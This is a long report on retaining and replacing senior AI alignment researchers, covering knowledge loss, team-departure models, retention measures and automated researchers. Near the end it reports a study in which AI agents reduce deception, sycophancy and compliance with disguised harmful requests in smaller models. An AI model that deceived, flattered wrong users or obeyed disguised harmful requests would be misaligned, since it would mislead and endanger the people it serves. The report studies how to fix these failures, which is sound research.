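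Mackenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence from history and from interviews with designers. Their 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, points out that Soviet designers tried to copy the first American bomb design from a detailed description supplied by a spy. This took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, though wartime destruction explains some of the delay. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on it. This suggests that a few experienced people may not be enough when a project draws on many different skills.

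MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling quickly as people retired or left. The designers insisted that their large computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement, though they had an interest in saying so because their jobs depended on that judgement.

No country in this account had forgotten how to do the work and then relearned it, so the argument is a prediction. Its estimate of how hard recovery would be is based on how long copying took.

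### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain's Astute submarine programme, by contrast, did lose know-how. RAND's 2011 history of the programme, written for the Ministry of Defence, traces much of the trouble to the gap of almost 20 years since the previous class, Vanguard, was designed. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many suppliers had left the industry.

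The yard had filled the gap by designing and building surface ships. This work kept some of the workforce employed but gave them little practice in the much harder job of building a nuclear submarine. When the Astute contract arrived, the submarine and the surface ships needed the same designers. Anyone counting shipbuilders would have overestimated how ready the yard was.

The ministry had lost experience too. It transferred responsibility for the design to GEC Marconi, a contractor that had never designed a submarine. It assumed that skilled officials would follow the work into the private sector, but many had already retired or changed careers. The ministry's staff at the yard fell from 50 during the Vanguard programme to four.

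The parties signed the contract in March 1997 but did not learn the extent of the problem until August 2002, when the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. It had no complete master plan to measure progress against, and the ministry had deliberately limited its involvement.

Recovery required people who had kept practising. From 2003, about 100 experienced designers and managers from the American submarine builder Electric Boat worked with the British team, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow. They helped set up the design software, began producing detailed drawings and taught the yard newer construction methods. An Electric Boat employee eventually became project director. By 2009, the estimated cost was £1.35 billion (53%) above the original contract price and the first boat was 57 months late, according to official figures cited by RAND.

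The gap in building caused only part of this. The agreed price had been implausibly low, inflation was higher than expected, and the yard changed owners three times in less than five years. New design software raised costs, although the ministry had expected it to save money. Some of these mistakes may have come from inexperience, since a more experienced ministry might have questioned the price. The £1.35 billion is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the cost of the lost know-how. RAND criticised the failure to allow for the gap when estimating cost and time, not the gap itself.

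A small team in which only one person understands a line of work is a closer comparison for alignment research, which is not about to stop for 20 years. If that person leaves, the team can keep the same number of staff and still be unable to continue that work.

### What an experienced alignment researcher knows

Some of what such a person knows is easy to write down, while some takes years of joint work to pass on.

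Research taste is among the hardest skills to pass on. Interviewees told MATS that it was perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah observes in *Research Taste Exercises* (colah, 2021) that taste is hard to work on deliberately. A researcher may learn within days whether an experiment was well designed but can need months to find out whether the project was worth starting, so two early-career years provide only a handful of lessons in choosing projects.

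A mentor can speed up the development of research taste. In an hour, an experienced researcher can comment on ten ideas that might each have taken a month to test. Juniors learn more if they guess the mentor's verdict first and then work out why they were wrong. One of Olah's exercises is to have someone experienced rate one's ideas. Reading papers is less helpful because they mostly report ideas that worked. A departing lead can leave a list of promising problems, but the successor still has to learn how to produce the next list. People also develop taste through their own failed projects, so joint work is probably the fastest way to learn it but not the only one. All this is advice from experience, and Olah describes his exercises as a rough note. Nobody seems to have measured how much time a mentor saves.

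Memory of unpublished failures is much easier to preserve. Researchers rarely publish experiments that didn't work, so only a few people may remember them. A log written at the time can record what the team tried, with which model and settings, and why they stopped. Notes written in the last two weeks before someone leaves will be worse, because the leaver has to guess which failures will matter. As with the laser, the decisive detail may seem insignificant until somebody proposes a similar experiment, so it helps if the leaver can still answer questions months later.

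A successor usually needs a handover period to learn a laboratory's code and training systems. Interviewees told MATS that navigating a large production codebase and quickly understanding existing infrastructure were essential skills. Some suggested that fellows should practise on shared computing clusters and contribute changes to a large codebase, as employees do. Documentation helps, but a successor learns most by running the system while the person who knows it is still there to explain the errors. Several engineers normally share this knowledge, so one departure does little harm unless a single person looks after a critical part. Much of the knowledge is also useless at other laboratories, just as heart surgeons' practice at one hospital did little to improve their results at another.

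Experienced researchers also know whose results need a second look, who is stuck but won't say so, and whom to ask about a particular problem. They can put some of this in a written evaluation, but its value depends on whether the reader trusts the writer, as with hiring references. Introductions during a handover help more. All but one of the links between laboratories that Collins traced built on an earlier relationship. One North American laboratory got its information because one of its members had been best man at the wedding of someone at the supplying laboratory. The only link that began with a letter was fragile until students went to work at the other laboratory.

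Supervision skill can't be handed over in writing either. A lead can leave a new supervisor useful notes on each junior's project and the kind of help they need, but knowing when to let a junior struggle and when to step in comes from supervising, preferably alongside someone who already does it well. The case of the people who had all the details of the laser but had never built one suggests that a supervisor probably also needs to have done the research. If so, a research manager can take over planning and career advice from a departing lead, but not the scientific judgement.

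Laboratories trying to build the laser often discovered what they had failed to ask only after a first attempt went wrong, which suggests how to run a handover. If a departing researcher spends the last month writing things down, the successor will first try the work after the researcher has left. It would be better for the successor to start running the project at once, while the researcher is there to see what goes wrong. Even then, a month is far too short to pass on taste or supervision skill, so an employer who wants to keep those has to pair people years before anybody resigns.

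### Two departures from a team of ten

Suppose a team has two senior researchers, one of whom is the research lead. It also has four mid-career researchers, with three, four, five and six years in the field, and four juniors, two in their first year and two in their second. These proportions are close to the worked example's at a 10% exit rate. Each senior closely supervises two juniors.

In the first case, both first-year researchers leave. In the second, the team lead and the researcher with six years' experience leave. Eight people remain in both cases.

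| | Two first-years leave | Lead and six-year researcher leave |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors left to supervise | Two | One |
| Juniors per senior | One | Four |
| Newcomers the team can start in the next two years | Six, including two replacements | Two at most |
| Work most likely to stall | Experiments the two were running | New projects on the lead's agenda, and anything the six-year researcher ran alone |
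| Time to train replacements from scratch | Up to a year | Seven years for the lead, six for the other |
| Loss to the future senior pool, measured in current seniors | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The remaining senior may have no room for a newcomer for two years if they take over the lead's juniors. The second-year juniors will need less attention after a year, but that only brings the senior back to a normal load of two.

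The first-years were running experiments that somebody else designed, so a supervisor can give the rest to another junior. The lead's experiments can also continue for a while, but without the lead it will be harder to decide whether to persist after an ambiguous result. The remaining senior can make those decisions if their agenda is close to the lead's, but will have less time for their own research.

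A team that loses its lead does not have to wait seven years for a new one if a colleague can step up sooner. If the researcher with six years of experience had stayed, that person would have been ready to take over in a year. The next in line has five years of experience and needs two more. At a 10% annual exit rate, the chance that the successor leaves before being ready therefore rises from 10% to 19%. This is why a team loses more when a lead and the likely successor leave together than when they leave several years apart.

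The last row of the table values exits by the method in the worked example, which makes the second pair worth about three and a half times as much as the first. That may understate the difference, since first-years are easier to replace. But the example also assumes that nobody supervises before year seven, while many mid-career researchers already supervise interns or fellows. If the three who remain each took on one junior, the team would be back to one junior per supervisor, though the supervisors would be less experienced.

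### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

One objection is that much of this expertise would soon have been worthless anyway. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. Barrow's experience was also partly obsolete. The yard had limited pipes to two metres, the length a worker could carry into the submarine, which required a great many welds. Its craftsmen were used to sparse drawings and relied on experience to fill in how to build things. When much more detailed drawings arrived, the old habits caused confusion and delay.

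The objection is strongest for code and training systems. If a laboratory replaces its main systems every three years, someone with six years' experience can't know the current ones any better than a colleague with three. When someone leaves, the laboratory then loses at most the time a competent engineer takes to learn the system, which would be much the same whoever left.

Knowledge of past failures goes partly out of date. An idea that failed because the models of the time were too weak may work on a newer one, and a senior researcher who remembers the failure may wrongly discourage someone from trying again. Failures caused by a flawed experimental design stay informative for longer, which is a good reason for a log to record why something failed. A researcher's judgement of colleagues also goes out of date as people improve or move on, but those who stay in the field update it without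 much effort.

Supervision skill should age slowly, because how to help a struggling junior depends little on which model the team is studying. Research taste is harder to classify, because part of it is knowledge of which methods currently work, which goes stale, and part is a general sense of whether an experiment could answer its question. MATS's interviewees expected taste and judgement to become more valuable as routine work changed. They also reported that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. But many of the interviewees were senior people assessing the value of seniority, and none of this was a controlled comparison.

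Rapid change could also weaken the case by shortening the time it takes to become senior. If four years were enough, the team of ten would have started with five people able to supervise, and losing the lead and the six-year researcher would still leave three for the four juniors. Some well-known alignment researchers did start leading very young. But if four years were normally enough, so many employers probably wouldn't report a shortage of people who can supervise, unless the number of juniors had grown too fast.

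## What organisations have done to keep mid-career researchers

Employers and funders have tried to keep experienced researchers with measures that address different reasons for leaving, such as a rival's offer or a grant running out. Few of these measures come with any evidence that they work.

No alignment organisation appears to have published the reasons its mid-career researchers gave for resigning. *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) combined studies of workers in general that measured their attitudes and circumstances and then recorded who quit. An intention to quit was the best predictor, with a correlation close to 0.4. Job satisfaction and commitment to the employer had correlations of roughly −0.2, and pay about −0.1. *Surveying the Forest* (Rubenstein, Eberly and colleagues, 2018) covered more than 300 studies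 and also found that pay was a weaker predictor than satisfaction and commitment.

These results suggest that an employer who relies on pay alone will not address most of the reasons people leave. But the studies mostly cover ordinary jobs, where a rival might offer 10% or 20% more, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to an offer several times higher.

### Pay and equity

In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered senior people in AI packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the offers drew more than 20 employees away from OpenAI, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. OpenAI responded in August with what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "special one-time award". According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI offers special bonuses to retain AI talent* (2025), top researchers could receive several million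 dollars and engineers an average of hundreds of thousands, paid quarterly over two years in cash, stock or a mixture. The award went to about 1,000 people, a third of the staff, and safety teams were among those eligible.

Each quarterly payment gives the recipient a reason to stay until the next one, but the payments end after two years, which is less than half of a five-year mid-career. If some recipients have only postponed leaving, departures may bunch in the second half of 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many recipients stayed, and outsiders cannot tell how many would have left without the award.

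Better evidence that bonuses work comes from schools. In *Would Higher Salaries Keep Teachers in High-Poverty Schools?*, Clotfelter, Glennie and colleagues (2008) studied a North Carolina scheme that paid $1,800 a year to mathematics, science and special education teachers in some poor or low-performing schools. They compared eligible teachers with others in the same schools, before and after the scheme began, and found that the bonus cut turnover by about 17%. Few of those teachers can have had an offer like Meta's, so the result doesn't show what it would take to match one.

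Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000. This was about 46% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of 6% at technology companies about to go public. Jacobs adds that the awards increase operating losses and dilute other shareholders' stakes, and that OpenAI expects their cost to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030.

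Many companies make new employees wait a year before they have the right to keep any of their equity, a rule known as a vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it altogether. Its stated reason was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). A cliff affects only people in their first months at a company, so ending it removes a small obstacle to leaving. The change mainly helps recruitment, but it also makes a move within the field less risky for a mid-career researcher, who no longer risks losing up to a year's equity if the new job ends early.

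Equity also stops retaining people once they can sell it. Wilson (2026) estimates in *AI liquidity* that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. A researcher with several million dollars can ignore a bonus, and can also afford to take a badly paid post at a non-profit, which would keep them in the field, or to stop working altogether. There is no public count of how many researchers do either.

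Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in summer 2025 that doing so would compromise the company's principles of fairness, because a person whom Zuckerberg happened to pick should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that at least two engineers left for Meta, while Amodei said several others had turned Meta down. The refusal addresses the resentment that selective awards can cause among those who don't get one.

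Jackson links the refusal to Anthropic's high retention rate, but SignalFire's figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023 and followed for two years. Nearly all of that period came before Meta's offers, so the figure can't show how well the refusal worked. Anthropic's staff also held shares in a company whose value was rising fast, so they gave up less money by staying than the refusal suggests. The policy probably works best for an employer whose staff believe in its mission and expect to become rich there.

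Government bodies and non-profits have no shares to offer and lack Meta's budget. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised total pay of £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025, depending on seniority, and about half of the top figure was a technical allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. The allowance narrows the gap with private employers, but the institute's top pay is still about an eighth of OpenAI's average stock award. US non-profits have to list their highest-paid staff in their tax returns, but the returns don't include career stages or departures. Neither the institute nor the large safety non-profits appear to have published evidence on how pay affects whether their researchers stay.

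### Barriers to leaving

A non-compete clause forbids someone who leaves a job from working for a competitor for a set time. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had such clauses for some of its staff in Britain, lasting six months for some and up to a year for some senior researchers, who stayed on full pay while they waited. Google said that it used them selectively. The clauses delay a researcher's move and make the researcher less attractive to a rival who needs someone now, but they don't address the reasons for leaving.

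The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) reviews the evidence on such clauses. One study it cites found that people stay with their employer longer where courts enforce non-competes more strictly, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. Another linked a change from no enforcement to average enforcement with 14% more training in new skills, presumably because employers are more willing to train people who can't take those skills straight to a rival. This is the best argument for non-competes in a field short of mentors, since a small team that spends two years of a senior's time on a junior gets little back if a large company hires that junior in the third year. But British data showed only slightly more formal on-the-job training and no increase in other kinds. Stricter enforcement also cut earnings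 by as much as 4%.

Non-compete clauses can also push people out of their line of work. Matt Marx of MIT studied more than 1,000 engineers and found that about a third of those with non-competes who changed jobs left their industry, often at a significant financial cost, according to MIT News. Some would probably have switched industries anyway, so a third is an upper limit on the effect of the clauses.

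Suppose that 15 of a company's 100 alignment researchers would move to other safety teams next year, and that a non-compete persuades six of them to stay. The company's exit rate falls from 15% to 9%, a clear success by its own records. But if three of the other nine leave the field instead of moving, the field loses people it would have kept without the non-compete. The six who still move lose up to a year, and in the worked example's growing pool, a one-year delay cuts a person's contribution to the future supply of seniors by about 13%.

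DeepMind's experience suggests that noncompete clauses don't do much to stop researchers leaving. In Zeki's data, the company's ratio of arrivals to departures fell steeply while it was using them. The ratio might have fallen further without the clauses, which bind only part of DeepMind's staff because California, where many of its American rivals are based, bans them.

British law may soon limit non-compete clauses. At present a non-compete is enforceable only if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, but an employee may obey an unenforceable one for fear of a lawsuit. In September 2026 a group of technology founders and investors urged the government to curb the clauses, and on 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans to restrict them, according to Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026). The Budget later that month repeated the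 commitment. According to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government has not chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold, or said whether the change would cover existing contracts. The government expects to set out its position in early 2027.

The competition regulator, the CMA (2026), favours banning non-competes below a certain salary and limiting their length above it. DeepMind's senior researchers would almost certainly earn more than any such threshold, so they might still face a shorter non-compete. Employers could also switch to long notice periods, which would keep people away from research in much the same way.

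In May 2024 Vox reported that staff leaving OpenAI could lose all their vested equity unless they signed an agreement not to disclose company information or criticise OpenAI. Euronews (2024) reports that Altman confirmed the clause a day later, said the company had never used it to take back anyone's equity, and said he was embarrassed. The company then wrote to former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reports that a spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI would also remove the non-criticism clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from the promise unless it was mutual.

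No public evidence shows whether the old terms kept anyone at OpenAI. They may have deterred people who wanted to speak freely after leaving, and they probably made it harder for remaining staff to learn why colleagues had gone. Safety researchers may see criticising their employer as part of the job, so such terms could easily damage their trust more than they improve retention.

### Longer grants and permanent posts

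Many people in alignment have no rival offer. Their grant or fellowship ends, the next application fails or arrives late, and they take whatever job they can get. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) compared staff in American biomedical laboratories whose main federal grant lapsed for more than 30 days before renewal with staff in laboratories whose funding continued. In laboratories with only one such grant, the gap raised the chance that someone no longer had a job in the United States by three percentage points, a 40% increase. About half of these people seemed to have left the country permanently, and they rarely published afterwards.

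The funders in that study eventually renewed the grants, so the laboratories lost people because the renewals were late, not because the funders judged their work to be poor. This is a strong reason for alignment funders to decide on renewals several months before the money runs out, or to pay a few months' salary when a decision is late. Both cost little compared with what the field has already spent on training the researcher.

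Fellowship programmes deal with the same problem by paying fellows for longer. MATS ran a four-month extension from April to July 2024 and has since made its extensions longer. For the 2024 extension, it accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. They needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and independent funding, generally from a grantmaker. About five months after the extension ended, 11 of the 18 fellows who took part in the follow-up were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three were unemployed.

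Without a comparison group, these results don't show how many of the 18 would have stayed in the field anyway, and the mentors had already picked the stronger candidates. Most of the fellows had wanted to join a leading AI company, but the follow-up found no clear case of a fellow who planned to do safety work at one and went on to do it. The extension gave them time to finish a paper, which helps with applications, but it did not create jobs. It may only have delayed some fellows' departure by four months.

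Longer grants also leave less money for newcomers. A funder who can support ten researchers at a time could award ten one-year grants every year or five two-year grants, so with two-year grants only half as many people can start each year. That is probably a good trade in a field limited by its number of mentors. A permanent post removes the renewal date altogether, but a small non-profit funded by two-year grants can't honestly promise one. No alignment employer appears to publish what proportion of its researchers are on fixed-term contracts, or whether they leave more often than permanent staff.

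### Roles worth staying in

Some people leave because their job has changed. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of cash-heavy offers, rivals' stock and falling morale. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Tom Hurd of Zeki said DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened as it tightened its publication rules. This timing suggests that changes in the job contributed to the losses, but rivals' shares also became much more valuable over the same years, so those changes may account for only part of the losses.

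An employer could respond by protecting research time and letting people publish. This takes some effort away from engineering and lets competitors see the company's results, both of which DeepMind's changes were meant to prevent. In alignment, this approach also keeps experienced people in roles where they can supervise newcomers.

Other researchers feel stuck because the only promotion on offer is to management. Many technology companies therefore have a second route on which technical staff gain pay and status without managing anyone. Some AI companies go further and give most engineers and researchers the same title, "member of technical staff". In *The Dual Ladder* (1986), Allen and Katz surveyed almost 1,500 engineers and scientists in nine American organisations about the careers they wanted. Many cared more about getting interesting projects than about promotion on either route. A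 better title would do little to make these people stay.

Promoting researchers without making them managers can keep excellent experimentalists who would manage poorly. But it also lets people who could become good supervisors avoid learning how, so it can help an employer keep staff while reducing the number of future mentors. To avoid this, employers could ask people on the technical track to supervise one junior researcher or fellow each year, without the hiring, budgets and performance reviews that put them off.

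Research managers address a different complaint, that senior researchers have too many people to look after and no time for research. In MATS's 2024 extension, mentors saw their fellows less often, while research managers met them regularly, often weekly, and helped them with planning, careers and papers. The fellows said the managers were more useful than during the main programme, although some never worked out what to ask them for. Only 16 people completed the closing survey, which measured satisfaction, not how many mentors or fellows stayed in the field.

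In the worked example, a field whose mid-career exit rate had doubled from 10% to 20% needed 1.8 times as many newcomers to keep growing as it had. Each senior could supervise 1.8 times as many people without working longer hours if research managers took over 44% of the supervision time. Managers can plausibly handle planning, progress meetings and career advice, but the senior still has to judge the science, which may well take more than half of the time. The field is also short of research managers, and some of the best candidates are mid-career researchers. Each one who switches eases the supervision problem but becomes less likely to lead research later.

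### Time off and lighter loads

Prolonged overwork is another reason researchers leave, and money does little to fix it. Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI was largely shutting down for a week so that staff, many of whom had been working 80 hours a week, could recover. OpenAI managers warned that Meta would use the break to press people into quick decisions. A week off may help tired staff, but they will wear out again if their workload stays the same.

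Some evidence supports longer breaks. *Sabbatical Leave* (Davidson, Eden and colleagues, 2010) compared 129 academics on sabbatical with 129 similar colleagues who kept working, and found that well-being improved among those on leave. The study did not measure whether they stayed in their jobs longer. No major alignment employer appears to publish a sabbatical policy for its researchers or any figures on part-time work. In a small team, a lead's six-month absence would leave juniors without a supervisor, as a departure would, but only temporarily. It could also show which of the lead's colleagues is ready to take on a more senior role.

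The closest thing to a retention scheme for researchers at this stage comes from medicine. In 2015 the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation set up its Fund to Retain Clinical Scientists, which gave ten American medical schools $540,000 each over five years. The schools used the money to support physicians who had recently joined the faculty and were doing research while caring for young children or sick relatives. Recipients did not have to cut their hours, and they could hire a research coordinator, technician or statistician to keep the project moving while they had less time for it.

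*From Stigma to Validation* (Jones, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with recipients, who said that the money had protected their research and that the award made them feel valued by their institution. Some had felt they had to hide their caring responsibilities. The early evaluations relied mostly on interviews and surveys, and the schools had picked the recipients from among applicants. Even if nearly all of them stayed in research, the evaluations couldn't show how many had stayed because of the fund. But the fund's design is worth copying because it reaches people when careers usually break down. An alignment funder could do the same by paying for a part-time engineer.

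Limiting the number of juniors per senior would protect both from overload, but it would also reduce the number of newcomers. In the worked example, if each senior took on a fifth fewer newcomers, the senior pool would keep growing at the same rate only if the mid-career exit rate fell from 10% to about 6%, or the senior exit rate fell from 10% to about 5%. Xing and colleagues found that trainees in small groups dropped out much less often, so an improvement of that size is possible, but even a modest cap could easily leave the field with fewer seniors.

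### What one prevented exit costs

Suppose a retention measure costs C per person per year, and it cuts yearly exits from 15% to 10% in a group of 20 mid-career researchers. Exits fall from three a year to two, so the employer pays 20C to prevent one exit. Of the other 19 researchers, 17 would have stayed anyway and two leave despite the measure.

The employer can compare 20C with the cost of training a replacement. If the person who would have left is in year four and a researcher costs $200,000 a year, four years cost $800,000. The replacement does useful work during that time, so this estimate counts half, $400,000, as training. Close supervision for the first two years might take a fifth of the time of a senior researcher who costs $400,000 a year, which adds $160,000. On these invented figures, a replacement costs $560,000, and the measure breaks even if C is $28,000.

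| Case | Exits prevented each year | Cost per exit prevented | Cost if C is $28,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure works as described | 1 | 20C | $560,000 |
| Only a third of the leavers would have left the field, counting only those exits | 0.33 | 60C | $1.7 million |
| Exits fall by 17%, as among the North Carolina teachers | 0.51 | 39C | $1.1 million |
| The employer can tell which ten people are at risk and pays only them | 1 | 10C | $280,000 |

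The second row matters most to a funder who cares about the field. A bonus that stops people from moving to another safety team protects one employer at high cost and adds nobody to the field, whereas a bridging grant goes to people who might otherwise leave altogether. The last row shows why companies like selective awards, and Amodei's objection describes their drawback. If OpenAI's award averaged $300,000 per engineer over two years and worked as well as the measure in the first row, OpenAI would pay $3 million for each departure it prevented. A company racing to release a model might gladly pay that, but few non-profits could afford to.

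The comparison in money also leaves out two drawbacks of replacement. In the worked example's growing pool, a replacement who becomes senior four years later than the person who left adds about 43% less to the future pool. Training also takes supervisors' time, which is hard to buy in a field limited by its number of mentors. Over a five-year mid-career, cutting the annual exit rate from 15% to 10% would mean that a cohort of 20 produces 11.8 seniors instead of 8.9. Producing the extra 2.9 seniors through training instead would take between six and seven more newcomers, and about as many years of a senior's working life to supervise them.

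### When leaving is the better outcome

Some researchers should leave. Someone who has spent four years on alignment and dislikes the work, or isn't good at it, will probably be happier and do more good elsewhere. A large quarterly payment gives that person a reason to stay and take up a senior colleague's time. This is a serious problem with paying everyone in a team, since the people with the weakest outside offers have the most reason to accept.

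Researchers who leave also take knowledge to places that lack it. The British laboratories in Collins's study learned to build the laser partly through people who moved between them. An alignment researcher who leaves a large company for a university or a new non-profit may likewise bring techniques that the company never published. The Department for Business and Trade cites an American estimate that banning non-competes would raise the number of patents by 20% to 34% a year, but notes that studies disagree on whether such bans increase innovation overall.

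Under a headcount rule, keeping a senior researcher could even lead the field to lose a future mentor, if the colleague next in line leaves for lack of promotion.

Equity also creates a conflict of interest for safety researchers, because those whose savings depend on the company's share price lose money if they successfully argue for delaying a release. Many will argue for a delay anyway, but giving them more equity makes that harder. Cash awards, secure posts, or grants from funders with no stake in the company would keep them without the same conflict.

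## Whether outside hires or automated research can replace lost seniors

Besides retaining researchers, employers can maintain the senior pool by hiring experienced people from machine learning, security or academia. AI systems can also already do some alignment research. If outside hires or AI systems supplied enough supervision, employers would still lose experienced staff to mid-career exits, but the losses would no longer compound. The losses would also have no time to compound if AI systems soon took over most of the field's work.

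### Experienced people from other fields

The earlier equation for the senior pool left out people who enter at the senior level. If E of them arrive each year, it becomes:

S(t + 1) = (1 − x) · S(t) + k · p · S(t − 6) + E

Suppose the same field of 100 seniors, whose mid-career exit rate jumps from 10% to 20%, now hires ten outside seniors a year.

| Years after the jump | Seniors if exits stay at 10% | Seniors at 20%, no outsiders | Seniors at 20%, ten outsiders a year |
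|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 203 | 156 | 197 |
| 10 | 413 | 245 | 327 |
| 15 | 838 | 379 | 533 |
| 20 | 1,703 | 593 | 858 |

After five years, outside hires have almost closed the gap. It then widens again, because ten people are a tenth of the pool at the start but only about 1% of it after twenty years. A fixed inflow makes the field larger without permanently changing its growth rate, so outside hiring has to grow with the field to make up for higher exits.

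The gains from outside hires also compound. Of the 265 extra seniors in year 20, only about 88 are outsiders. The other 177 were trained by those outsiders or by people the outsiders had trained.

These figures assume that outsiders supervise as well as existing seniors from their first day. If each instead needs two years in the field first, with a 10% chance of leaving each year, an outsider is worth 0.61 of a current senior, by the same method that valued keeping someone in year 4 at 0.48. If these people were easy to find, hiring one would do more for the future pool than preventing a year-4 exit.

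Entering AI safety does not seem easy for experienced outsiders. In the 2026 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. Hiring rounds were long, three organisations said they had difficulty reading credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which of their achievements would count. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had attended. One candidate with about 15 years in digital products found that organisations could not say how they would use those skills. Seven candidates could no longer justify the effort, and five had turned to their own projects.

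These candidates came mostly from technology, policy, operations, law and communications. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how a machine-learning professor would fare, though that kind of outsider could most directly replace a lost research lead. Employers created some of the obstacles and could remove them, but interviews with applicants can't show whether the candidates would then have done the jobs well.

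How much an outsider has to learn depends on the job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from the spring of 2026, notes that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from anywhere, but programme and talent managers generally need to know the field. For senior operations posts, employers mostly find either juniors who share the field's concerns or experienced people who don't. Security is more promising, since nearly half of the AI companies' posts on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information-security skills and few programmes teach those skills for AI.

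| What a lost senior provided | How soon an experienced outsider could provide it | What the outsider would still have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Running a growing organisation | Almost at once | Who is who in the field |
| Planning, coaching and managing people | Within weeks or months | Enough of the research to notice when a project is stuck |
| Machine-learning or security engineering | Within months | The employer's own systems |
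| Supervising experiments | Within months, for someone who has done similar work | Which alignment results hold up, and what others have tried and dropped |
| Choosing alignment problems | Probably after a year or more | Which questions matter, and which only look as if they do |

The times in the table are estimates, and people in the field disagree about some of them. 80,000 Hours suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers, and that someone who has run a team of 30 or more could help lead a safety organisation without much direct experience of AI. In separate interviews with AI safety organisations, one person thought a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought context takes weeks to acquire and seniority matters more.

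Nobody appears to have measured how long it takes to learn to choose alignment problems. An experienced machine-learning researcher already knows how to scope a project and when to abandon one, so this part of research taste should transfer. Outsiders may even have an advantage. After eminent life scientists died, outsiders who entered their subfields often wrote highly cited papers that drew on different earlier work. But new hires will need to ask the remaining seniors many questions during the first year or two, taking up time that was already scarce. Ten outsiders joining a field of 100 seniors could probably learn without much trouble, but a nonprofit that has just lost one of its two seniors may have nobody free to teach the replacement.

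### Automated researchers

AI systems might make it unnecessary to replace senior researchers who leave. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in smaller models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on several public benchmarks and posted the result for the other four to build on. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

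The best automated methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. Twenty-eight human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the computing for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea.

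Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it scored. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which makes them look better. The humans averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, so most were around the start of mid-career, and Chen and colleagues add that these participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

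The study's most relevant result for the loss of seniors comes from comparing 30 groups of agents that started from a human's idea with 30 that chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. If that held for alignment research in general, the field would lose much less when a research lead left. But agents working on a benchmark get quick feedback, so a poor starting idea wastes an hour or two. Someone had also already decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them, and Chen and colleagues expect humans to keep choosing or building the benchmarks.

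*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without that help. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on the same Claude model, with six days, $3,000 for the model's use and additional computing for experiments. One question, on how to control the personas that language models adopt, came from a team including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, so it was fairly close to alignment. The other was how to detect that a model's data have changed. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

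Both reviewers rejected the work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their opening hypotheses resembled the human authors' initial ones. But they tested these on small or hand-picked datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within about ten hours and settled for negative results. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

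The agents failed mostly at research taste, that is, at knowing when an idea has had a fair test and when to start again. They could come up with reasonable ideas and run experiments, which is roughly what employers want from juniors, but they couldn't judge whether the results were any good.

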